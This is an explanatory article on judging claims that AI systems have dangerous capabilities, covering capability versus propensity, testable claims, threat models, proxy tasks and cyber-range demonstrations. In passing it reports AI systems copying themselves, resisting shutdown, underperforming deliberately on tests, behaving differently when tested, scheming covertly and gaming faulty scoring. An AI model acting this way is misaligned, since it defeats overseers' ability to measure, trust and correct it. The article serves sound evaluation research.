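# Evaluating claims about whether AI systems can be built with dangerous capabilities

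## What it means to say that a dangerous AI system can be built

In AI safety research, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that removes or weakens an obstacle on a credible path to serious harm. The standard examples are breaking into a defended computer network, helping a novice make a pathogen, and doing AI research without people. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers have tested AI systems for such abilities since about 2023, and they often disagree about what the tests show. Some of this disagreement is about the evidence, but much of it arises because people use the phrase "can be built" for at least three claims that require different evidence.

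### Models and the systems around them

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. Its rules come from training rather than being written by hand. During training, an algorithm runs the program on a huge body of text, images or sound and keeps adjusting the program's numerical settings, called parameters or weights, to improve the outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of tasks, can be much cheaper. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model produced.

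Most people use AI models only as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in many steps. An agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it pursue a goal with little supervision. For example, an agent asked to repair a broken program can read the files, edit them, run the tests, and try again if the tests fail.

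Developers also add safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) that limit what users can get from a model. These work best while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that lag holds, safeguards can limit access to a new ability for roughly that long before open-weight models have it too.

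### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is what a system would reliably succeed at if it tried, given stated tools and resources. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), is the source of this wording. They put "tried" in quotation marks because their account does not require a model to have intentions. They mean a general ability, like a batter's ability to hit home runs, rather than a prediction about the next pitch.

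Harding and Sharadin count only the trained core as the model and treat everything around it as background conditions, which testers can and do vary. On that view, the claim "this model can break into that server" is incomplete until it specifies the tools and software the model would have to work with. They also distinguish claims about models from claims about users. It might be false that a model can create malware but true that inexperienced programmers can create malware with its help.

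Propensity is what a system tends to do unprompted, as distinct from capability, which is what it is able to do. An agent that can find a way round a password check when asked has the capability to do so. If the same agent is told only to fetch a file and starts looking for a way round a password check it meets, it is showing a propensity.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. For capabilities they use a standard curve from the theory of examinations, in which the probability of success on a task is

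$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how abruptly failure turns into success. When $\theta = b$ the system succeeds half the time, and extra ability never lowers the score. For propensities, the paper multiplies a rising curve of this kind by a falling one and rescales the result, so that success is likely only within a band between too little of the tendency and too much. The paper's example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars, with average payoffs of 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A very cautious system takes the certain 10 dollars and a reckless one takes the chance of 500, so both choose badly even if both can work out the averages.

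When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted the results better than either did alone. The experiment measured mild tendencies, such as a preference for red over blue, so it supports treating capability and propensity as separate quantities but provides little evidence about how often models do anything dangerous. The distinction still matters when interpreting dangerous-capability tests. A system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate will probably do badly on a persuasion task, and a tester who concludes that it cannot persuade has mistaken a low propensity for a missing capability.

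General ability is also a poor predictor of propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models choose harmful tools, compared models' safety scores with their ranks on a popular public leaderboard of chat models. The correlation was about 0.10, which means a linear relationship accounts for roughly 1% of the variation.

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and it depends on much outside the model. The agent that can get round a password check poses little risk on an isolated test machine. If thousands of anonymous users can run it while most servers still have the flaw, the risk is much larger, though the agent's capability hasn't changed. Risk also depends on the people using the system. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups set on causing extreme harm often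 fail.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, explains how single scores can mislead about risk. A high score for hazardous knowledge can overstate the risk because the model may refuse to share what it knows, while a high refusal rate can understate it because the few answers the model does give may contain usable content. The first point depends on the refusals holding up, which is a poor assumption for an open-weight model. Shevlane and colleagues' more cautious rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its own propensities are bad. This is the main reason to test capability separately.

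### Three claims in one phrase

The demonstrated claim is that someone has shown an existing system performing the dangerous task. Evaluators can check this claim by examining what the system did, under what conditions, and with how much human help.

The latent claim is that an existing model would have the dangerous capability after modest further work, such as better tools or fine-tuning. GPT-3 gives good reason to take this claim seriously. It had existed for many months before researchers showed that, with no change to the model, it performed significantly better when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step. Shevlane and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for an ability that a model already has but the research community has not noticed. "Modest" is a vague term. Many projects fall between a week of prompt-writing, which is modest, and a second training run that costs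 as much as the first, which is not. A careful latent claim therefore specifies a budget for the further work.

The projected claim is that known methods and available resources would be enough to build a system with the dangerous capability, though nobody has built one. No test of an existing model can settle this claim directly, so the evidence has to come from trends, weaker systems, and arguments about what is still missing.

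Suppose a company announces that its agent has taken over every machine in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, with no defenders present. One reader checks the logs and accepts the demonstration, but denies that known methods would produce an agent able to take over a bank's network while the bank's security staff are watching. Another reader rejects the demonstration because the same logs show that an engineer helped the agent past the hardest step. She still expects that a bigger training run with existing methods would produce an agent that could take over the bank's network under those conditions.

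Neither reader contradicts herself. The first accepts a claim about the practice network and denies one about the bank. If the agent had taken over the bank itself, there would be nothing left to project. A reader can therefore consistently accept the demonstrated claim and reject the projected one only when the projected task is harder than the demonstrated one. Arguments go wrong when "it can do this" refers first to the easier task and then to the harder one, and nobody points out the change. The second reader rejects the demonstrated claim and accepts the projected one, which can be consistent even when both claims are about the same task.

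Real documents take mixed positions like this. Casper and colleagues accept experiments in which AI systems copied themselves or resisted shutdown as early evidence about component abilities, but not as evidence that current systems could escape human control altogether. On biology, however, they make a claim about something nobody has seen, writing that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years".

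### Where the tests came from

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed dangerous-capability evaluation as a distinct kind of test. The group of 21 came from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from several universities and research institutes. Existing tests covered problems such as bias, untruthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text. The group wanted tests aimed at harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, AI development and self-proliferation (roughly, a system's ability to get out of its local environment and pay for its own running). They also proposed separate tests of a system's propensity to cause harm, which they expected to be harder to build. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research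 Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind piloted a set of such tests on the Gemini 1.0 models. They reported early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Those models are now several generations old, and the tests were easier than their name suggests. In an undated talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong described the hacking tasks as puzzles designed mainly for entertainment and training, and said that none of the tests in the suite yet reached the level at which drastic action would be justified. She said most scores rose by about 20% between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two or three months apart. A few weeks of ordinary elicitation work (deliberate effort to get a model's best performance) then added roughly another 30%, revealing capability the model already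 had.

Developers then tied decisions to such tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published frameworks for doing this by April 2025. Each framework specifies in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The capability level at which the developer must act is called a threshold.

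In July 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that multiple developers could no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk, and that some reported the same for cyberattacks. Ruling out a capability means concluding from evidence that it is absent at a stated level, while ruling it in means concluding that it is present. "We cannot rule it out" does neither, so it is not a demonstrated claim. Casper and colleagues also say that current tests are generally too weak to rule out any given harmful capability. If they are right, the statement would be true of nearly every capable model, and it is informative mainly because developers that used to consider their evidence reassuring no longer do.

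### Who makes the claims, and what depends on them

A finding that a system is dangerous can lead a developer to add safeguards or to withhold a product that cost billions of dollars. The developer therefore has an obvious reason to find its model harmless. It may also have some reason to advertise how powerful the model is, so outsiders will find it hard to guess which way its claims are biased. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models and have less money at stake. Regulators are involved because laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to identify and assess risks.

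Some sceptics doubt a particular demonstration, others doubt that present methods lead to anything gravely dangerous, and others grant the capability but question the danger. After Phuong's talk, an audience member remarked that a biology professor could perhaps also help someone build a bioweapon, and that many people would welcome a world in which everybody has access to a professor. Phuong replied that wider access is usually good, though perhaps not when it makes bioweapons easier for undergraduates to build. The exchange shows why knowing what a model knows is not enough to determine what difference it makes to the person using it.

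Governments that act before the evidence is strong may impose ineffective or unnecessary rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected from serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. It is most severe for projected claims, because strong evidence for them may be available only once the system exists.

### The kinds of evidence

People on all sides draw on the same few kinds of evidence:

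- Question sets test knowledge. On a virology test, human experts scored 22.0% and the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick 27.3%, give or take 7.4 points, according to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).
- Agent tasks give a model tools and a goal, such as solving a hacking puzzle, and record whether it gets there.
- In expert probing, specialists question a model at length and look for abilities or weaknesses that a fixed test would miss.
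- Controlled trials compare people who have the model with people who have only the tools they had before; the difference is called uplift.
- End-to-end demonstrations run a simulated attack, or a large part of one, from start to finish.
- Real incidents show what happened outside the laboratory, as when Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks.
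- Forecasts extend trends or pool expert judgement; the forecasters whom Google DeepMind consulted expected models to reach some of its critical levels as early as 2025 or 2027.

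## Stating the claim so that a test can answer it

Anyone who wants to test the claim "AI can break into a company's network" must pick an AI system, decide who is using it, choose a network and settle how often the attack has to work. Two honest testers can get opposite answers because they chose differently. The remedy is to write these choices into the claim before anyone runs a test.

### The parts of a testable claim

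A testable claim fixes the system, the actor, the outcome, the conditions, the success rate, the budget and the date.

The claim must identify the system by more than the model's name. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, separate the identity of the system under test (its version, and whether anyone has fine-tuned it) from its operating context, which includes the settings, the tools and any limit on computation. The claim must also specify whether the safeguards are on, because a test with safeguards measures the product that the public can use, while a test without them measures what somebody could do with the model after stealing it or getting past the safeguards.

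The actor is the person or group using the system, along with the skills, money, equipment and access they already have. Some claims have no human actor because they concern an agent working alone. The outcome should be something an observer can check, such as whether a copy of a particular file has left the network. The conditions cover the target, its defences, the attacker's starting point and how much human help the agent may get.

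Extra runs can't correct for badly chosen conditions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, write a model's score on test item $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's real ability on the item. The next three terms are shifts due to the wording of the question, to settings such as the amount of randomness in the output, and to context such as standing instructions. The dots stand for other shifts of the same kind. Only $\varepsilon_i$ is random, so repeated runs average it out but leave the shifts in place. Even a thousand runs with a bad prompt would give a precise estimate of $\theta_i$ plus the shifts, rather than of $\theta_i$ itself.

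A claim should state the success rate and the budget together, because an actor who can make a hundred attempts can tolerate a low success rate. The budget should cover preparing the system as well as each attempt. The claim should also include a date, because better tools can make an old model more capable and defences change.

Published claims often lack some of these parts. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clear structure, but they couldn't tell whether "the model" included a scaffold and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also found no definition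 of severe harm, so they defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

Claims that sound alike can also differ in whether they describe what a system can do or what people have already done with it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two companies' thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's, as then worded, was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Google DeepMind's required that someone had already used the system to speed up AI development, and that progress had accelerated substantially as a result. A tester can check for Anthropic's threshold before release, but a system can meet DeepMind's only after people have used it. A powerful system that nobody uses could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not DeepMind's, while an assistant too limited to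 replace a researcher might meet only DeepMind's if thousands of engineers used it.

### Three versions of one sentence

The table turns the sentence about the company's network into three testable claims. All the values are invented.

| | Practice-network claim | Novice claim | Crew claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Model M in a named scaffold, safeguards off | Public chat product built on M, safeguards on | Open-weight model N, which the crew has fine-tuned |
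| Actor | Nobody after the start | One person with office IT skills and no hacking experience | Four experienced criminals with their own tools |
| Outcome | Control of all 30 machines in a cyber range | A copy of the customer database of a 200-person company | A copy of the same database |
| Conditions | Starts with an employee's login; no defenders | Starts from outside; staff respond in office hours | Starts from outside; security team on duty day and night |
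| Success rate | At least half of runs | At least 1 company in 20 | At least 1 company in 5 |
| Budget | 24 hours and $500 of computing per run | 30 days and $2,000 per company | 90 days and $100,000, including fine-tuning |
| Date | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 |

The practice-network claim could be true while the novice claim is false, because the public product might refuse to help, the agent might depend on the login it starts with, or the company's staff might notice the intrusion. The reverse is also possible, because the novice needs only one database and can step in when the system gets stuck. On the practice network, the agent has to control all 30 machines, so it would fail if even one were well protected.

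The crew claim could be true even if the AI contributes nothing, since four experienced criminals may be able to hack one company in five with the tools they already have. A claim about people using AI therefore needs a baseline, which is the success rate of similar people without the AI system. If a journalist reported any of the three claims as "AI can hack companies", readers couldn't tell which one the evidence supported.

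### When a system counts as able

A success rate isn't quite the same as a capability. Harding and Sharadin define a capability as reliable success at a task if the model "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of conditions in which, over a range of examples, the model succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

The part about explanation excludes flukes and tricks. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. Harding and Sharadin propose a check. The answer should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter, such as writing "plus" instead of the plus sign. The tester discards outputs that fail this check and measures success on the rest.

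A success rate can be measured per attempt or per request, and the two can give very different numbers. Suppose a model refuses 960 of 1,000 requests to attack a practice machine, attempts the other 40 and succeeds in 38. It succeeds in 95% of its attempts, while a user who asks for an attack gets a working one 3.8% of the time. The 95% is the better guide to what someone could do after removing the refusals, but if the model attempted only a narrow range of tasks, its results are weak evidence about the others.

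A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a model with only basic training may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format. It may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one, which is some evidence that it has the ability.

Some results fit the account less well. Suppose an agent takes over the practice network once in a thousand runs. That one success establishes little, since a program that typed random commands would also succeed eventually. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on what reinforcement learning adds to models' reasoning, uses two cut-offs for the probability of solving a task, a tiny $\epsilon$ and a higher $\delta$. Below $\epsilon$ the model effectively never solves the task, and above $\delta$ it solves it reliably.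 In between, a success may be a lucky guess. But $\delta$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so someone still has to choose it.

For an attacker, the choice depends on the cost of trying again. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this comes to about 63%. If a run costs $5 (an invented figure) and the attacker can recognise a success, a campaign costing $5,000 will work more often than not. If "can" means succeeding at least half the time, it is true that "the agent can do it for $5,000" but false that "the agent can do it in one run". Against a company with alert staff, the early failures would give the attacker away and make later attempts much less likely to succeed. The formula no longer applies there, and a success rate of one in a thousand may give the attacker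 almost no chance of succeeding.

Harding and Sharadin's account lets testers vary the conditions of a test in the model's favour, and human hints are one of those conditions. Taken too far, this would credit a model with solving a problem when the prompt contains the solution. A tester can check for this by giving a wrong hint. If the agent follows it and fails, the person giving the hints was probably supplying the knowledge. Even a useful, honest hint counts only if the actor in the claim could have given it. An engineer who tells the agent which server to examine is providing knowledge that the novice doesn't have, so the result supports a claim about experts working with the agent but not the claim about the novice.

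Success after retraining is stronger evidence that the original model had an ability when less retraining was needed. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that if very little fine-tuning is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest using the amount of computation needed to measure how hard the ability is to bring out. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that prompts can raise the same problem. A model that can add may learn to multiply from a prompt that thoroughly explains the method, and it is then unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or created one. When the paper appeared, there was no reliable way to tell. Testers don't need one for most claims about danger, because an attacker with the resources to retrain the model ends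 up with a working system either way. The claim should therefore be a latent one, with retraining included in its budget.

The idea of "trying" may not apply to some systems. Training a model to refuse mostly changes whether it tries, and clever prompts or a little fine-tuning can often undo the change. Harding and Sharadin also consider a hypothetical model whose training worked so well that no prompt could get it to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. The same objection arises for people. Someone with a paralysing fear of water might swim if she tried, yet be unable to try. One fix is to require that the action leading to success be practically available, meaning that the model has some real chance of taking it. For a tester, whether this holds depends on how much work it would take to make the model try,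 and so on the test's budget.

For some models, the word "tried" adds nothing to the claim. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes researchers who used models trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria. The models generated thousands of candidates. The researchers built and tested nearly 300 of them and found 16 that worked. The useful claim is that this laboratory, with these models and this selection method, gets a working virus from about 5% of the designs it builds.

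### Finding the step that stops the actor

To tell whether a capability is dangerous, a tester has to know how it could lead to harm and what obstacles could prevent that. A threat model specifies who does what harm, by which steps and with which resources.

Cybersecurity already has a standard way to break an attack into stages. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a seven-stage version in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. It runs from reconnaissance, through delivering the attack and exploiting a weakness, to taking remote control and carrying out the attacker's purpose. They studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and drew up seven typical attack chains. For each chain they looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, effort or knowledge. They used records of past break-ins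 and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage is relative to the others. After finding the bottlenecks, they chose tests for those stages.

A small calculation shows why the bottleneck deserves the attention. Suppose a novice has these chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded (the numbers are invented): 0.9 for finding a target, 0.02 for getting in, 0.5 for reaching the database and 0.5 for copying it out unnoticed. The chance of completing the whole path is

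$$0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0045,$$

or about 1 in 220. An AI system that makes the search for targets perfect raises this only to 0.005. One that raises the chance of getting in to 0.4 takes it to 0.09, a twentyfold increase. For a criminal crew that already gets in 40% of the time, the same system changes nothing at that step.

CSIS uses a metaphor of ladders and gates to explain why the effect of AI depends on the actor. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible, and the ladder is the actor's resources and expertise. Each actor starts with some rungs, and AI may add others. The metaphor is limited because some rungs can't replace others. For example, an actor with a perfect explanation of uranium enrichment would still need centrifuges.

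The primer also gives six questions for a test to answer, and they work well as a check on the novice claim. The harmful outcome is a stolen customer database, the actor is a person with office IT skills and $2,000, and the bottleneck is getting in. The next question is what the AI changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. In the invented example, it improves reliability at one step from 2% to 40%. The questions also cover the human interventions and physical constraints that remain. The novice still has to pay for the product, notice when it goes wrong and get the data out without attracting attention.

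The sixth question is whether the same capability also helps the defence. It may, since the company can run the same system on its own network and fix the weaknesses it finds. This affects the overall risk, but a tester should assess it separately from capability, because a company that could have protected itself but didn't is still open to attack.

### Choosing a safe task in place of the harmful one

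Testers can't let a novice attack a real company, so they use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the harmful one. The right proxy depends on the conclusion the tester wants to draw. A tester who wants to rule a capability out needs a necessary proxy, meaning that any system able to do the harmful task must also be able to do the proxy. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set this condition in *Declare and Justify* because they are concerned with developers who treat failure at a proxy as evidence of safety. Ruling a capability in requires a sufficient proxy, one that a system could do only if it could also do the harmful task.

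Few proxy tasks are both necessary and sufficient for the capability being tested. Finding a flaw in a small program is necessary for some kinds of break-in but far from sufficient for any of them. Taking over a faithful copy of a well-defended company, with staff responding, is close to sufficient but not necessary, since a system that fails may still be able to break into a company with weaker defences. A tester who wants to be able to conclude either that a system has the capability or that it lacks it usually needs both a hard proxy and an easy one.

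In biology, a good laboratory protocol isn't sufficient proof that its writer could carry it out. CSIS reports a study in which access to a leading model greatly improved non-experts' odds of writing a workable protocol. A separate trial found that access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task in a real laboratory. The studies differed, so their results aren't directly comparable.

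Necessity is also harder to establish than it looks. Jo and Wilson describe a family of models from educational testing in which a task draws on $K$ separate skills. Let $S_k = 1$ if the system has skill $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The system has what the task requires when $\eta = 1$, and there are two simple ways of combining the skills:

$$\eta_{\text{AND}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} S_k, \qquad \eta_{\text{OR}} = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1 - S_k).$$

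In the AND case, one missing skill makes $\eta$ zero, so a failed test of any single skill can rule out the whole task. In the OR case, one skill is enough. The steps of a particular route into a network mostly combine by AND, but the different routes combine by OR. A system that can't find flaws in software might still get in by persuading an employee to hand over a password, and a tester whose only proxy was a software puzzle would miss that route. The models also allow for slips, when a system fails despite having the skills, and for guesses, when it succeeds without them.

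Meta's safety framework, according to an extract in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), tests whether a model can "uniquely enable" one essential part of a path to catastrophe. If the model can't help with that part, it doesn't open that path. If it can, Meta looks for further barriers along the path before concluding that the catastrophe is achievable, since enabling one essential part is necessary but not sufficient. The word "uniquely" may be too narrow. On a strict reading, a model that made the essential step ten times cheaper would not count if an existing tool could already do it, even though the lower cost might bring in many new attackers.

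A model can also pass a proxy test by reproducing an answer from its training data. Rodriguez and colleagues reduced this risk by using 50 challenges that were not public.

### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

Concluding that a model is safe because it fails every proxy test depends on several assumptions. For existing models, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list the assumptions that the threat models are complete, the proxies are valid and the elicitation is adequate. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and outside experts to review the result.

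A threat model fails if it omits a way that harm could happen. DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that an AI system with unintended goals would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. In response, the reviewers cited two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and neither event was an attack. But the CrowdStrike outage, which caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, shows that a single change can get through ordinary controls and do severe damage. A test of stealth therefore can't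 rule out this kind of harm from an AI system that has permission to make such changes.

Barnett and Thiergart think a complete threat model may be achievable for misuse, where evaluators have to anticipate everything a human attacker would think of. Even this is difficult when the attacker is a state with a large budget. They consider it much harder for AI systems acting on their own, because a system might notice a path that no human has considered. Proxy tests have the same weakness, since a system that works differently from a human may not need the skill being tested.

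Whether elicitation is adequate depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators need to get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could. That is easier if they have a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while the public has only monitored access. They lose this advantage once the model's weights are public. For a system acting on its own, evaluators must get close to the true limit of its abilities, and they will fail if better methods exist that they don't know about or if the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify assuming that evaluators have come close enough to that limit. Inadequate elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that most risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case.

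Developers who test for future dangers also assume that a warning will come in time. They look for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably write basic programs before it can write a complicated one with a hidden back door. This approach fails if the dangerous ability doesn't need the precursor, or if both arise together from a common cause.

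Testing for a precursor also fails if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is too short. Barnett and Thiergart measure this gap in training computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests each time training computation quadruples, and that the dangerous ability appears at three times the computation at which the precursor appears. If the precursor appears just after a test, the dangerous ability will appear before the next one, without warning. The developer has to test often enough to detect the precursor while there is still time to build safeguards. In cybersecurity that time may be short. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

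Two further assumptions are that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including better data, better training methods and more computation, and that they can use this information to make accurate forecasts. When Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024, evaluators had no track record of making such forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to stop whenever a developer can't show that the assumptions very probably hold. They also believe that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so their rule would stop a good deal of work at once, and a developer who thinks the danger is remote has reason to reject it. Readers who reject the rule can still use the list to identify unsupported assumptions.

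### Naming the result in advance

Before testing, the evaluators should write down what each possible result would mean. Otherwise, once they see the results, they can too easily call a success unrepresentative or a failure unlucky. For the practice-network claim, which requires success in at least half of runs, they might plan 40 runs. Success in 26 or more would rule the capability in, success in 14 or fewer would rule it out at that level, and 15 to 25 would leave the question open. A system that really succeeded half the time would have about a 4% chance of succeeding in 26 or more runs, and the same chance of succeeding in 14 or fewer.

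Before concluding from a high score that the agent has the capability, the evaluators should confirm from the logs that nobody gave unlisted help and that the agent took over the machines instead of exploiting a fault in the scoring. Before concluding from a low score that it lacks the capability, they should confirm that the tools worked, that the team spent its full elicitation budget and that the agent made real attempts. If the agent refused in 30 of the 40 runs, its low score doesn't count as a negative result, because most of the test never took place.

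A negative result also rules out only what the claim states. Ruling out a 50% success rate doesn't rule out a 10% rate, which might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. An evaluator worried about such an attacker should specify a 10% success rate in the claim and plan enough runs to detect it.

The plan should also list later events that would invalidate the conclusion, such as a better scaffold or a newly fine-tuned version. Similarly, DeepMind's reviewers wanted the company to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate its argument. They asked because the argument depends on the AI lacking situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth. These abilities also make an AI product more useful, so the developer is working to create them.

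## Running a demonstration and reading a success

A system can fail a test because of poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability, but a success has fewer possible explanations. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a success as a lower bound on capability, meaning that the system can do at least that much, even if its upper limit is unknown.

The bound covers the task the system actually did, under the conditions in which it did it. If testers pick tasks at random from a large set and a system solves 60% of them, they can expect it to solve about 60% of the rest, but they can't expect the same on tasks from a different set. So even a genuine success can lead people to make a false claim about a different or harder task. The system may also have reached the goal without doing the work the test was supposed to measure, in which case the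 success isn't genuine.

### Checking how the system succeeded

An evaluator should start with the training data, because a model that has read a test's solution can pass without being able to work it out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model it began releasing in September 2026, scored 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, the model scored 39.0% on a new version that used software flaws from the previous three months. Recent flaws are less likely to appear in training data, so memory may explain part of the gap. But the new version was created because the old one had become too easy to distinguish strong models, so the new tasks may simply be harder. To isolate the effect of memory, an evaluator would need old and new tasks of equal difficulty.

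The next step is to read the record of the run to see whether the system did the intended kind of work. An agent asked to find a flaw in a program might instead find the answer in a file the testers forgot to delete, and it would get the same score.

Human help can be hard to spot in a published result. An engineer may restart a stuck agent, suggest where to look, or report only the best of several runs. The evaluator should ask for every message a person sent during the run and the number of runs the team left out.

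Test networks also have bugs, such as a leftover password or an open connection, that can give the system access it was supposed to gain on its own. The success still counts, but only as evidence that the system can succeed when it starts with that access.

Scoring programs can have bugs too, and may accept an answer that doesn't meet the goal. Many hacking tests reduce this risk by hiding a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers that the system has to find and report. A system is very unlikely to guess a long flag, but it could still get one in a way the rules forbid, so evaluators need to read the record even when the scoring is sound.

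Finally, the evaluator has to compare the test setting with the real one. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own cyber ranges. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and they poorly represented the monitoring of a defended network. A system may also be able to tell that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently than it would elsewhere. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its operators.

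### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The model finished all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

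Three successes are enough to show that the model can complete a long attack. They don't show that it succeeds in at least half of runs, but an attacker who makes three independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 66% of the time.

The design of the network limits what can be concluded from the result more than the success rate does. AISI deliberately left a route through The Last Ones, so a solution was certain to exist, and the defences along that route were weak. The result supports a claim about small, poorly protected networks, but it provides little evidence about well-protected company networks, because a model could complete all 32 steps without meeting a strong defence.

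### What AISI built next

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results from the hardest range. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to test whether models can find and use an attack path in a company network where nobody has planted one.

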